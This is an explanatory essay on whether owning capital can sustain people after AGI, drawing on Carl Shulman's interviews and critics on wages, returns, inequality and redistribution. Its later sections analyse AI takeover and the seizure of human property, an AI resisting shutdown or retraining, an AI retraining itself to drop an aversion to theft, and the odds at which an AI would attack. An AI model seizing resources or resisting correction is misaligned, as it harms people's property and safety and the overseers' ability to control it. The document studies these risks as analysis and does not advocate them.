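# Can people stay rich by owning capital after AGI? Carl Shulman's argument and its critics

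## What did Shulman say about wages and capital?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially every job a human can do, including directing robots. Most households depend on wages, so AGI raises the question of how they would get an income. One common answer is that people who own shares, property or other investments could live well on the returns, even if no employer had a use for them. People often credit this answer to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has studied the economics and risks of advanced AI since the 2000s.

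Their source is usually a 2023 interview of about eight hours, which Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, published in two parts. Shulman was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* covers how AI could speed up its own development and then the building of robots. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* covers AI takeover, the far future, and why financial markets did not seem to expect any of this.

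Capital means things people own that help produce income, such as machines, buildings and company shares. Land and other natural resources are counted separately because nobody can make more of them at will. The labour share is the part of total income that workers receive as pay, and the capital share is the part that owners receive. In a June 2026 episode with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch, Patel put the labour share at around 60%, roughly where it has been since before the Industrial Revolution. Trammell's explanation is that no industry has yet automated a product's entire supply chain. People still add about half the value of American computers and electronics when the work of making the production machinery is included. He expects AGI to change that for at least some goods.

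Nowhere in nearly six hours of published conversation does Shulman claim that people could live on capital once wages collapse. He does say several things that point that way, scattered across answers to different questions:

- Wages make up more than half of the world economy, and AGI would automate the work behind them.
- Once robots are about as numerous as people, human labour loses its value even as "hands and legs".
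- Chips and robots would earn back their cost in weeks or months.
- Investors who see this coming should demand a much higher return on their money.
- If AI is aligned, meaning actually motivated to serve the people it acts for, then a person who is weak and outclassed could still rely on the law for protection and on AI advisers to steer clear of scams.

Readers who take this list to mean "own shares and you will be fine" are also assuming that ordinary people own enough of the right assets and that their claims to them will survive. Shulman did not take the survival of those claims for granted, since he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. When the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked him in 2024 about people who could no longer earn a wage, his answer rested mainly on redistribution and natural resources (*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security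 after AGI (Part 1)*).

### The case against human wages

Shulman gave the wage figure when Patel asked how anyone could afford to train models tens of thousands of times larger than GPT-4. He replied that the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, that workers receive between $50 trillion and $70 trillion of it, and that AGI would automate all of that work and keep growing. He argued that a payoff that large would justify almost any spending to reach it, as long as the result was not a catastrophe.

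Shulman was estimating the size of a market, though his number is easy to misread as a forecast of what owners will collect. If competition between AI suppliers drives the price of an hour of legal work from $300 to 30 cents, lawyers lose their $300 and their clients save nearly all of it, so very little goes to whoever owns the chips.

Economists usually answer the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do by pointing to comparative advantage. Say a robot can assemble 100 phones or clean 10 rooms in an hour, and a person can assemble one phone or clean one room. The robot is better at both, but in the time it takes to clean a room, it could assemble 10 phones, while the person could assemble only one. So everyone gains if people clean and robots assemble, and the person can earn up to 10 phones an hour instead of one.

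Shulman replies that this leaves out everything a worker needs besides time. A person in the clean room of a chip factory sheds skin cells, and also needs air, floor space, tools and materials that would all yield more with a robot. He compares employing the person to letting a gorilla wander around a china shop because it has been trained to pick up a box, most of the time, in exchange for a banana. Suppose a workbench brings in $1,000 an hour with a robot, after paying for the robot, and $50 with a person. Giving the bench to the person costs the owner $950 an hour before any wages, so the owner would lose money by hiring the person at any positive wage.

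In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell argues that wages rise after full automation in the most straightforward models. People will be as physically capable as before, and unless robots are better than them at every task by the same proportion, there is room for trade. He points out that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. He also thinks wages could fall to zero, partly because people might have to compete for scarce things that work requires. Whether people keep earning wages therefore depends on how scarce those things are. If robots can make more equipment at almost no cost, letting a person use some of it sacrifices little output, and people keep earning. If the equipment takes up land or energy in limited supply, people don't get hired.

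Cheap workbenches would not remove a second obstacle to employing people. In the 2026 episode, Patel suggested that firms will organise production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and exchange information in forms people cannot read. Trammell agreed that humans would fit badly into such a process, citing a model in which one poor component spoils the whole product. Firms today may hold back from automating nine-tenths of a job if the AI does it slightly worse than a person, and later they may refuse to give a person the last tenth for the same reason. This seems to make Shulman's case fairly strong inside factories and laboratories.

 

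Put more plainly, a person can slow such a process down even where space and tools cost nothing.

Wages might well rise before they fall. Shulman expects AI to master thinking before many robots have been built, and in 2023 the robot industry made only hundreds of thousands of machines a year. For a while, human workers would be "more valuable for their hands than their heads". Someone with no training could wear a headset and a smartphone, and an AI would watch through the camera and talk them through each movement. Mean world income was about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earned over $100,000, so he thought such coaching could raise typical productivity five or ten times. He did not say how much of that output workers would receive as pay.

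These workers would be building the robots that replace them. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimated that the same mass of machinery would make about a billion human-sized robots. An industry ten times larger could make 10 billion a year, so a few billion human workers would hardly matter for physical tasks. He guessed that robots would overtake human arms and feet in less than a year, which would leave workers little time to save for the rest of their lives.

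### Would people still pay for people?

Workers who are useless in a factory may still be valuable to customers who want a human being. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are valued partly because a person provided them. He argues that as automated goods become cheap, spending and jobs will move to this sector, much as American workers once left farms for factories and offices. He was more careful when speaking to Patel, and presented the shift as a scenario whose conditions economists should measure. In his example, AI might take over a doctor's insurance forms and calls to drug companies, but patients might still pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support.

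Imas has some evidence from an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people valued a human artist's print well above an AI's. When they heard there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, but the price of the AI print did not change. People seemed to be paying for a connection with one particular artist.

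Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no premium for human-made products. Their 1,025 participants designed computer games with an AI coding agent, bought games, or did both. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games that an AI had designed alone and 37 cents for games that a person had designed with the agent's help. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who the designer was and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference well within chance. The result is evidence against a general taste for human-made products, but it has little bearing on nurses or tutors, because people play a game without meeting its designer.

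Trammell accepts that the human sector exists but doubts that it will grow to matter much. For it to account for most spending, people would have to tire of machine-made goods faster than machines can increase their supply. He imagines a Mongolian in the distant past predicting that people would soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. He thinks this will probably continue, "though it could go either way".

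In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman answered the claim that nobody will ever want a robot nanny by listing what parents want from a nanny and describing how a mature technology would provide it. The robot would be available day and night, which no single human can be. It would be wittier than the best teacher alive, have learned from millions of other children, and give expert medical care in an emergency. It would never harm the child or slack off when the parents leave. He also argued that if incomes are roughly equal, buying an hour of human care takes about an hour of your own work for someone else. Few people would spend all day looking after a stranger's child to pay for a worse nanny for their own. He added that billionaires could wait on one another if they loved having billionaire waiters, but they don't spend their fortunes that way.

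The list of advantages is persuasive for parents who care about results. The argument about cost is weaker than it looks because it assumes equal incomes. If a few people own most of the machines, one of them can buy hundreds of hours of human work with one hour's income, and the swap no longer looks unreasonable. Human wages would then depend on how much owners choose to spend on hiring other people. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which invests it in data centres.

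My-guess-style certainty is out of reach here, but paid human work of some kind looks likely to survive, and it could even pay well.

 

Wages could be high, though, even if labour's share of income were low. Shulman allowed in 2024 that a typical person might earn $500,000 a year, but still expected that to be small compared with what redistribution could provide. For workers to keep close to 60% of all income, spending on human services would have to grow as fast as machine output.

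### What machines would earn

Shulman began his case for high returns with an advanced AI chip that costs "tens of thousands of dollars" and, he supposed, could do work for which a skilled professional charges $100 an hour. At a price of $30,000, for example, the chip would earn back its cost in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous work, and would earn about 29 times its cost in a year. Elsewhere in the interview, he thought a future chip might bring in close to $10 million a year, because the best software engineers earn millions and a chip can work all 168 hours of the week. At that rate, a $30,000 chip would pay for itself in a little over a day.

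Robots take longer to pay for themselves. A factory worker might earn $50,000 a year, while a robot that matched the best workers and ran around the clock might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. A $50,000 robot would pay for itself in two months if it produced $300,000 a year, or in three months if it produced $200,000.

These calculations leave out electricity and repairs. More importantly, they assume that an hour of machine work sells for as much as an hour of human work, which can be true only for the first machines. Ten million such chips running nonstop would supply as many hours as 44 million full-time professionals. Adding that many lawyers and engineers to the market would push the price below $100 an hour.

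When Patel remarked that this was the financial return, Shulman agreed and said that the physical return would "diverge" from it. By physical return he meant how quickly a set of computers, robots and factories can produce another such set. The closest he came to explaining the divergence was an earlier remark that profit margins on chips could shrink as production grows. The usual economic explanation is competition, since high profits draw in more producers and the price of machine work falls towards what it costs to supply.

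Trammell gave Patel an example of how much the two returns can differ. Suppose one robot can turn into 100 robots within a year. The interest rate measured in robots is then about 10,000%. If the price of a robot falls by 98% over the same year, the 100 robots are worth as much as two were at the start, so the owner has doubled their money. If the price falls by 99%, the owner has made nothing.

Shulman's estimate of how fast the physical economy can grow depends on how quickly a factory has to recover its cost. A firm that expects to use a factory for ten years can spread the cost over ten years of output. In an economy that doubles every year, the factory has to recover most of its cost in the first year, which multiplies the capital cost of each robot by about ten. Shulman estimated that mass production, better designs and no longer paying people for mental work would cut costs by a factor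 of ten or more, roughly offsetting that increase. He concluded that the stock of robots could double in less than a year, and later in months.

Falling prices can help people who live on savings. Trammell described them as equivalent to high interest rates, since in both cases a little saved this year buys a lot next year. The exceptions are things that machines can't make more of, such as land or another person's time. Robots and medicines might cost almost nothing while a house in a good location costs more than ever.

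### What markets made of it

If investors believed all this, prices should reflect it. Nobody would lend at 2% if they could put the same money into machines and double it within a year or so. Patel asked whether Shulman expected interest rates to rise. Shulman said yes, because investors who notice what is happening should demand a much higher return, assuming that companies compete for their money. He expected to see the effect first in the share prices of AI companies and chip makers.

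Such a rise would hurt some owners of capital. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worth about $82 when investors want 2% a year, and about ten cents when they want 100%. Someone who had saved for AGI by buying long-dated bonds could lose nearly everything just when returns on new machines were highest.

Shulman conceded that in 2023 market prices did not match his view. If investors had expected AI to send the world economy "skyrocketing into the stratosphere" within ten years, AI firms would already have made up a large fraction of all invested wealth, and they did not. But in the 2010s he and others had worked out which firms would gain if he was right, including the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, and those picks had generally beaten the market. He accepted that his view contradicted the efficient market hypothesis, the idea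 that prices already reflect what investors can know, and predicted that prices would keep moving towards his view.

In June 2026, Patel reported that an H100, the Nvidia chip that was new when he interviewed Shulman, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though computing hardware normally loses value fast as better chips arrive. Smarter models had made each hour of computing more valuable. This supports Shulman's view of the demand for AI work, and it means the competition that should reduce the chip's earnings had not yet caught up with demand. But the rent on one scarce chip falls far short of showing that capital in general can double in a year.

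## Who would own the wealth, and what about people with no savings?

Even if property rights hold after AGI arrives, a high capital share makes people rich only in proportion to the capital they own, and most people own very little.

In the first quarter of 2026, the poorer half of American households owned 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds, according to the official estimates in the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* (2026). The next 40% owned 11.6%, down from 21% in 2002, and the richest tenth owned the other 87%. These figures include shares in private as well as listed companies, but they count workplace pensions separately, so they somewhat understate what middle-class savers have.

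The top 1% held $28.3 trillion of these assets in late 2025, about half of the total, according to Federal Reserve figures. Total wealth is less concentrated, partly because many families own homes, but CBS News reported that the top 1% still owned 31.7% of it. That was their highest share since records began in 1989, and about as much as the bottom 90% owned combined. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of stock market gains. If AGI raises share prices much further, most of the gain will go to the same households.

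### If the economy grew 100-fold

Suppose world output grows from today's $100 trillion a year to $10,000 trillion, with prices unchanged. These sums are illustrations, not forecasts:

- A $50,000 holding that keeps its share of the economy becomes worth $5 million.
- A $50,000 holding that loses 90% of its share becomes worth $500,000.
- A person with nothing still has nothing.

A starting sum of $50,000 is realistic for some fairly poor families. The Federal Reserve puts the financial assets of the poorer half of American households at $3.4 trillion, or roughly $50,000 per household before debts. But that is an average, and Trammell and Patel (2025) write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

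People who own assets could also easily end up with a smaller share of total wealth. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is about the worst asset to own when everything else is automated. Most of its price pays for an ageing building and for being near other people. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which has room for solar panels. People who own stocks can fall behind too, if new companies that they don't own take over the market, or if they spend their returns while other owners reinvest theirs.

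Redistribution would reach people who own no stocks. If governments divided 20% of that $10,000 trillion equally among 8 billion people, each would get $250,000 a year. The owner of a $5 million portfolio would have to spend 5% of it every year to match that. Dividing only 1% would give each person $12,500 a year, which is what everyone would get today if the world divided its entire output equally.

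### An income that needs no savings

Shulman made much the same calculation in 2024, when Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, asked him whether people who hadn't saved would become an underclass. Shulman said he wasn't worried, because governments already redistribute a significant part of output, and in some countries public spending is around half of GDP. If they keep doing so while wealth rises a hundredfold or a thousandfold, people would end up hundreds of times richer on average. He thought resources from space could eventually pay for "billionaire levels of consumption".

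Wiblin suggested that 1% of world output might be enough for everyone to live in luxury. If output grew to 100 times today's level, 1% of it would be $12,500 per person, which is only today's average output per person and not enough for luxury. At 1,000 times today's level, the share would be $125,000 each.

Unlike income from private investments, this money would go to people as citizens, whether or not they had ever bought a share. They would depend on having some political influence or on rulers willing to pay. Shulman also warned that old investments could lose value relative to natural resources. If a factory cost $100 million to build and robots can now build an identical one for $1 million, nobody will pay much more than $1 million for the old one. The land under it could hold its value better because robots can't reproduce land.

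Natural resources are also easier to tax, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land. High taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and building, which leaves less to share out. Suppose a company could earn $1 million a year from solar panels on a patch of desert, after all costs except rent. If the government auctions the right to use that desert, the company will still build at any rent below $1 million. Shulman therefore expected auctions to discourage very little production once natural resources are what limits the economy.

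Shulman thought voters in a democracy would obviously prefer the $100 million a year they might receive from land and resources, even if a typical person could still earn $500,000 a year. Paying that much to 8 billion people would take $800,000 trillion a year, or 8,000 times today's world output, so he must have had in mind a mature economy rather than the first few years after AGI.

Some countries have far more land per person than others. Shulman compared Singapore, with about 8,000 people per square kilometre, to Australia and Canada, with two or three. But he pointed out that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters. Industry might also be limited by how much waste heat the planet can release, in which case countries would need to agree on heat quotas. They could allocate these by population, and do something similar with resources in space. He also mentioned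 allocating by past economic contribution, which would favour countries that are already rich.

Trammell and Patel doubt that taxing natural resources would raise enough money. They estimate that natural resources earn around 5% of world income today, and a tax can't take more than a resource earns, or nobody will want to own it. Taking all of that 5% in the 100-fold economy would give everyone $62,500 a year. That would end poverty as we know it but leave 95% of income with workers and the owners of machines.

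They agree with Shulman that in the very long run, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world, nearly all income goes to the owners of resources. They disagree with him about how long that takes. Until then, governments that now rely on taxing wages would need another source of money to maintain even today's redistribution.

### When the recipients can copy themselves

A year earlier, Shulman had described how a basic income could fail even if it were well funded. Patel had asked whether the far future would be Malthusian, meaning that populations grow until their members can barely survive. Shulman imagined a government taxing natural resources to pay an equal basic income to every mind above a certain level of complexity. AIs can copy themselves, and each copy would qualify for its own payment, so it would make sense to keep copying until the payment only just covers the cost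 of running one more mind.

Suppose the fund pays out $2,000 trillion a year, split equally, and an AI costs $10 a year to run. With 8 billion recipients, each gets $250,000 a year. If AIs also count as recipients and the total number doubles every month, it reaches 200 trillion in about 15 months, and each share falls to $10, which is enough to run an AI but not enough for a human to live on. The $10 is an assumption, but a mind that runs on 20 watts, like a human brain, would use perhaps $10 to $20 of electricity a year at current prices.

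One remedy is to give each person, organisation or country a separate endowment of resources that the others can't draw on. A neighbour who makes a million copies of an AI would then have to support them without using your resources. Another is to require anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum endowment. If the minimum were $1 million, someone with $5 million could create four minds and keep $1 million.

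Shulman saw problems with both approaches. Separate endowments are hard to reconcile with continuous global redistribution, which would keep pooling the wealth they are meant to keep apart. A strict minimum could forbid creating a mind that would live far better than anyone does today, merely because it would lower the average. A government could also pay only humans, but that would exclude AIs that might have a moral claim to support.

 

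Separate endowments bring back something close to private wealth, with the difference that everyone starts with some.

### Would inequality keep growing?

A basic income could end poverty and still leave most wealth with a few families. Trammell and Patel discuss this problem by responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating unless something like a war or a heavy tax interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many tools, so when the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. This limited how concentrated wealth became, but it would stop happening if robots didn't need workers.

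Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for listed shares. If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would become about as unequal as ownership. Trammell and Patel suggest the coefficient for income would then be perhaps 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

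In practice the rich save more, and small differences compound quickly when returns are high. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 30% a year, but one reinvests half of its earnings and the other reinvests 90%. After 30 years, the first has about $66 million and the second about $1.3 billion. The first family is still rich, but it owns about a twentieth as much as the second.

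The rich may also earn better returns, because they can invest in private companies that small savers can't easily buy into. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. And after AGI, a family that spent its fortune would have no way to earn another one, whereas today its children could at least get jobs.

They mainly propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They single out inheritances because people seem to care less about their heirs' money than their own, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving. The tax would have to be global, or investors would move to lower-tax countries. An investor who puts all new money into the lower-tax of two countries would have twice as much there as in the other after about a decade at a 5% return,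 or after a year at a 100% return.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects to both the prediction and the tax. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 60% or 70%. For the share to approach 100%, either people must have no advantage at any task, or capital must keep accumulating indefinitely. Investors will keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because it quickly makes existing machines obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn 33% of its cost a year, however many already exist.

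If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax on returns means they will fund only projects that earn at least 10%. Projects that would have earned 7% don't happen, so workers have less equipment and wages fall. Albrecht points out that a global agreement on the tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but not from saving less.

This is a serious problem while most people live on wages. It matters much less to people with no wages or savings, who have no pay to lose and would receive part of the revenue. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, even more than a capital tax does now, but think it would be worth it. Albrecht also notes that governments could tax consumption or land instead. Trammell and Patel have since added that a consumption tax could equalise what people have to spend, but that a flat one would still let ownership concentrate.

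Other critics question whether owning machines will pay so well. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) relays a thought experiment by the economist Garett Jones in which machines become so abundant that they are free, like air, and the capital share falls to zero. Trammell has partly retreated, accepting in his later Forethought essay that it is "too quick" to conclude that robots or their owners will earn more than workers just because robots can do everything people can, since customers may insist on people for some things.

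### Cheques or shares

Governments could give people an income or give them the capital that produces one. Imas compared the options when he and Trammell spoke to Patel in June 2026. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax pays the most to people who earn nothing and less to people who earn more. For example, it might pay $20,000 minus half of what you earn. Someone with no job would get $20,000, someone who earns $10,000 would get $15,000, and someone who earns $40,000 or more would get nothing. Imas liked that a negative income tax would insure everyone from the day it became law.

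He worried about what happens when people can't work and the next government stops paying them. Under universal basic capital, each person would own shares outright, with the same property rights as any other shareholder. But those shares would take years to produce much income, so they would be little help to someone who loses a job in six months. He expected governments to combine several of these policies.

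Someone would also have to choose the shares. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and a robotics company took over the market. Buying a little of everything would help, as long as the fund could invest in private companies. Trammell thought the problem of access to private companies was manageable, since they made up well under 20% of the value of American companies of any size, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long.

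Trammell also wanted to treat what to tax and what to hand out as separate questions. A government could raise money with a broad tax on consumption, buy shares at the market price and give them to everyone, without seizing any particular company. But people who own shares outright can sell them. In their essay, Trammell and Patel suggest that the government might need to limit how fast people can spend their capital, because anyone who ran out would have nothing to live on or leave to their children.

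### Countries with little AI industry

Redistribution within a country does little for people in countries with little wealth to redistribute. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once workers are no longer needed, which would leave the gaps between countries about as large as the existing gaps in capital per person. Oil or minerals would help some poor countries, but foreigners often own those resources, including about half of South Africa's.

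Patel asked what India or Nigeria should do. Trammell's priority was for them to buy a stake in the world economy early, through a national investment fund or by subsidising citizens to buy shares. If returns are very high, even small savings could grow into much larger sums. For example, a fund worth $100 per person would cost Nigeria about $23 billion, which is a lot for a poor country. If the fund kept its share of a world economy that grew 100-fold, it would be worth $10,000 per person, though that would be a modest sum in such a rich world.

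The importance of owning the right shares depends on who captures the gains from AI. Imas contrasted electricity, where most of the benefit went to the people and firms that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept much of it. If AI is like electricity, and free models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, Nigeria could use AI directly and buy an ordinary index fund. If a few companies keep the profits, Nigeria would need to own shares in those companies. Patel doubted that Nigeria owned much of Anthropic or SK Hynix, the South Korean memory chip maker.

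Trammell would still train people to use AI, in case AGI takes longer than expected. Patel was sceptical, because a bad education system is one reason some countries are poor. Imas replied that poor countries sometimes skip a stage, as Nigeria did with mobile banking, which he said is much more common there than in Germany.

Shulman aimed his advice at countries with bargaining power. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and he thought it should ask now for assurances, perhaps in a treaty, that it will share in the benefits. He also wanted countries to secure a promise that whoever leads in AI won't claim the oceans and space. A country that contributes nothing essential to AI has much less leverage to demand either, and its people would have to rely on a broader international agreement or on the generosity of richer countries.

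## Would AIs or governments seize what people own?

A share certificate or a treaty is worth something only as long as somebody will enforce it. In 2023, Patel asked Shulman how biological humans could still matter among artificial minds far more powerful than any biological one. Shulman answered that personal strength matters little even today. Most people would lose a fight to the death and couldn't hold off an army, but they keep their homes and savings because courts and police protect them, and the people who run those institutions want to enforce their rights. If AIs take over this work and also want to enforce those rights, a weak person could be just as safe. AI lawyers would explain laws too complicated for any human to follow, and AI advisers would work out which votes best protect a person's interests.

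The argument for living on capital therefore depends on alignment. Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at 20% or 25%, up from perhaps 10% in the 2000s, when he expected the world to have decades longer to prepare. His estimate covers the overthrow of the world's governments, but not a government using perfectly obedient AIs to seize its own citizens' property. The chance that people keep what they own is therefore presumably lower than 75% or 80%.

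Alignment might not have to be complete, though. Shulman pointed out that it is much easier to check whether an AI has stolen something than whether its plans for society will turn out well. Developers may therefore be able to train a strong aversion to stealing even if they fail to give the AI exactly their own goals. Such an AI might prefer a world without human landlords and still refuse to help evict them. Shulman thought these aversions would leave an AI fewer workable plans for a takeover, but he allowed that it might retrain itself to remove one.

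### Who controls the police?

Patel suggested that most people don't try to seize power because they have absorbed moral rules. Shulman thought this was only part of the reason. Humans are also roughly equal in strength, and everyone else vastly outnumbers any one person. A thief can't use what he steals to make a million copies of himself and staff the army with them. Even a dictator needs a large coalition of supporters.

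Shulman used "hard power" to mean control of the physical means of force. Governments have always had to recruit soldiers and police from some part of the population and keep them loyal. In a democracy, the majority of voters roughly matches the majority of the security forces, so soldiers are less likely to fire on protesters when the government does something unpopular. Automated forces would remove that check. If a large population of AIs could take over at once by working together, Shulman said, it would be "a challenge" to design a government that could stop them from expropriating or killing humans.

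Much depends on who sets the AIs' motives. Shulman mentioned someone who had reversed a GPT model's political leanings with a little extra training on conservative text. If setting an AI's real motives becomes as easy as changing that model's answers was, whoever trains the AI police will decide whom they are loyal to.

By his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman thought democracies would probably redistribute more after AGI, but dictatorships would no longer need their citizens as soldiers or taxpayers. Oil already gives some governments an income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. Norway and Alaska had elected governments before their oil money arrived. Norway saves its oil money in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend. In Equatorial Guinea, whose president took power in a 1979 coup, a small elite captured most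 of the oil money and much of the population stayed poor. Three cases can't prove much, but they suggest that people should secure their political rights before their governments stop needing their work.

People can sometimes escape a bad government by emigrating. Today the government loses workers and taxes when they leave, but a ruler with enough robots might be glad to see them go. Other countries would also have less reason to take them in. If a country pays each of its 10 million citizens $250,000 a year from a fixed fund, admitting another 10 million people on equal terms would cut the payment to $125,000. That would still be a good income, so a generous country could afford it.

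A democracy could also train its automated police to refuse to confiscate property without a court order, or to ignore a president who has lost an election. Such police might be more reliable than human officers, whom a ruler can bribe or frighten. But a dictator could use the same training to keep his regime in power forever. Shulman imagined a democracy in which one election in 50 produces such a dictator. With an election every four years, that democracy would have a 36% chance of lasting two centuries.

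### What if AI society runs 1,000 times faster?

Shulman also worried that AIs might go through centuries of political change in a few calendar months. Suppose an AI society thinks 1,000 times as fast as people do and seizes all human property, on average, once every 1,000 years of its own experience. That works out to about one seizure per calendar year. If seizures came at random, people would have a 37% chance of getting through the first year without one.

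A calendar century would contain 100,000 subjective years. For a 90% chance of no seizure in that time, the rate *r* per subjective year must satisfy

e^(−100,000*r*) = 0.9

which gives a rate of about one seizure in 950,000 subjective years. No human legal system has lasted even a hundredth as long.

Shulman replied that speed also makes people take the danger seriously. Societies neglect problems that might arrive in 50 or 100 years, but a war or an expropriation that could happen this year gives everyone a reason to set up lasting safeguards first. His example was a treaty that permanently bans war with weapons of mass destruction. He also thought it would be worth losing a year or two to manage the change better.

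The calculation assumes that the risk grows in proportion to thinking time. This is plausible for plots and ideologies, which AIs could develop as fast as they can talk to one another. It is less plausible for anything that requires building factories or moving equipment, because physical work won't go 1,000 times faster just because planning does. Shulman's constant rate shows what happens if safeguards don't improve, but they could improve as quickly as the threats. If the risk were 1% in the first subjective century and halved each century after that, the total risk over all time would be about 2%.

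Slow human reactions would be a problem either way. An AI society at that speed would go through a year in under nine hours, so 19 years of its politics would pass between an investor's weekly checks of her accounts.

### Would AIs rather trade or take?

Some writers think AIs would have selfish reasons to respect human property even if nobody managed to align them. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about sharing laws with robots than sharing values. He compared the situation to choosing a country to retire in, where you need the locals to respect your property but no longer need them to value your skills. He thought human retirees could live comfortably among robots for a long time if the robots used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves.

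Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AIs may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Under current law an AI is its developer's property, and a company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI then has reason to resist, which gives humans reason to act first.

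Salib and Goldstein want the law to let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because no judge would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in return for a cancer treatment. If both sides expect to keep making such deals, the profits can add up to more than either could gain from a war.

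War is also wasteful. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. But a stronger AI would demand a larger share. If it had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect about 98% from fighting. Leaving aside gains from trade, humans could safely hold only about 2%. In the 100-fold economy, 2% of output would still be twice what the whole world produces today. An AI that could win at no cost and no risk would have no such reason to leave people anything.

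Shulman considered the same choice long before his interviews, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AIs with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and protect themselves. Shulman compared what an AI could expect from cooperating with what it would get from a successful or a failed attack. If it gets 60% of what it wants by cooperating, 100% by winning and nothing by losing, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If its wants are so easy to satisfy that cooperating gives it 99%, that chance must be above 99%. Shulman therefore suggested that, if nobody can make AIs reliably safe, developers could build ones with modest demands and people could credibly promise to treat them well.

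Trade offers less protection to people who live on their investments. Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal "will generate no human safety" once people have nothing to offer. They think AIs might keep hiring people if AIs are short of computer chips, which humans don't need to survive. But if AIs are short of energy, they would do better to take the power supply. People could also sell land or minerals, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. So the argument is weakest when wages have disappeared and people need their capital most.

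### Could AIs rob humans and spare each other?

In *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, Guive Assadi tries to make an argument that doesn't depend on human labour. He also wants AIs to own property, but his reason is that they would then have something to lose if property stopped being safe. He points out that private and state property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and that the other 49 states could amend the constitution, take all of it and easily win the war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

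Assadi's main historical example is Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation between 1918 and 1921 and requisitioned crops from peasants. In a 2026 interview with Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. The First World War and the civil war caused part of that collapse. Investors lost nearly everything. The French had put about 12 billion francs into Russia by 1914, or $2.3 billion at the time. The Bolsheviks cancelled the old government's debts in 1918. In 1996, after eight decades of inflation, Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the claims.

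This example gives Assadi only limited support. Lenin went ahead because he expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within six months, so the threat of economic ruin protects owners only from people who expect it. The Russian government was also robbing people who grew the food and ran the factories, whereas shareholders who produce nothing could disappear without any direct loss of output. Seizing their property would hurt AIs only if it frightened other AIs.

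Filan objected in the interview that AIs could distinguish those who do useful work from those who don't, protect one another's property, and take everything from humans. Assadi replied that AIs will become obsolete too. An old model that had saved its wages would then be in the same position as a human shareholder, so the rule "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" would also harm any AI that plans to retire.

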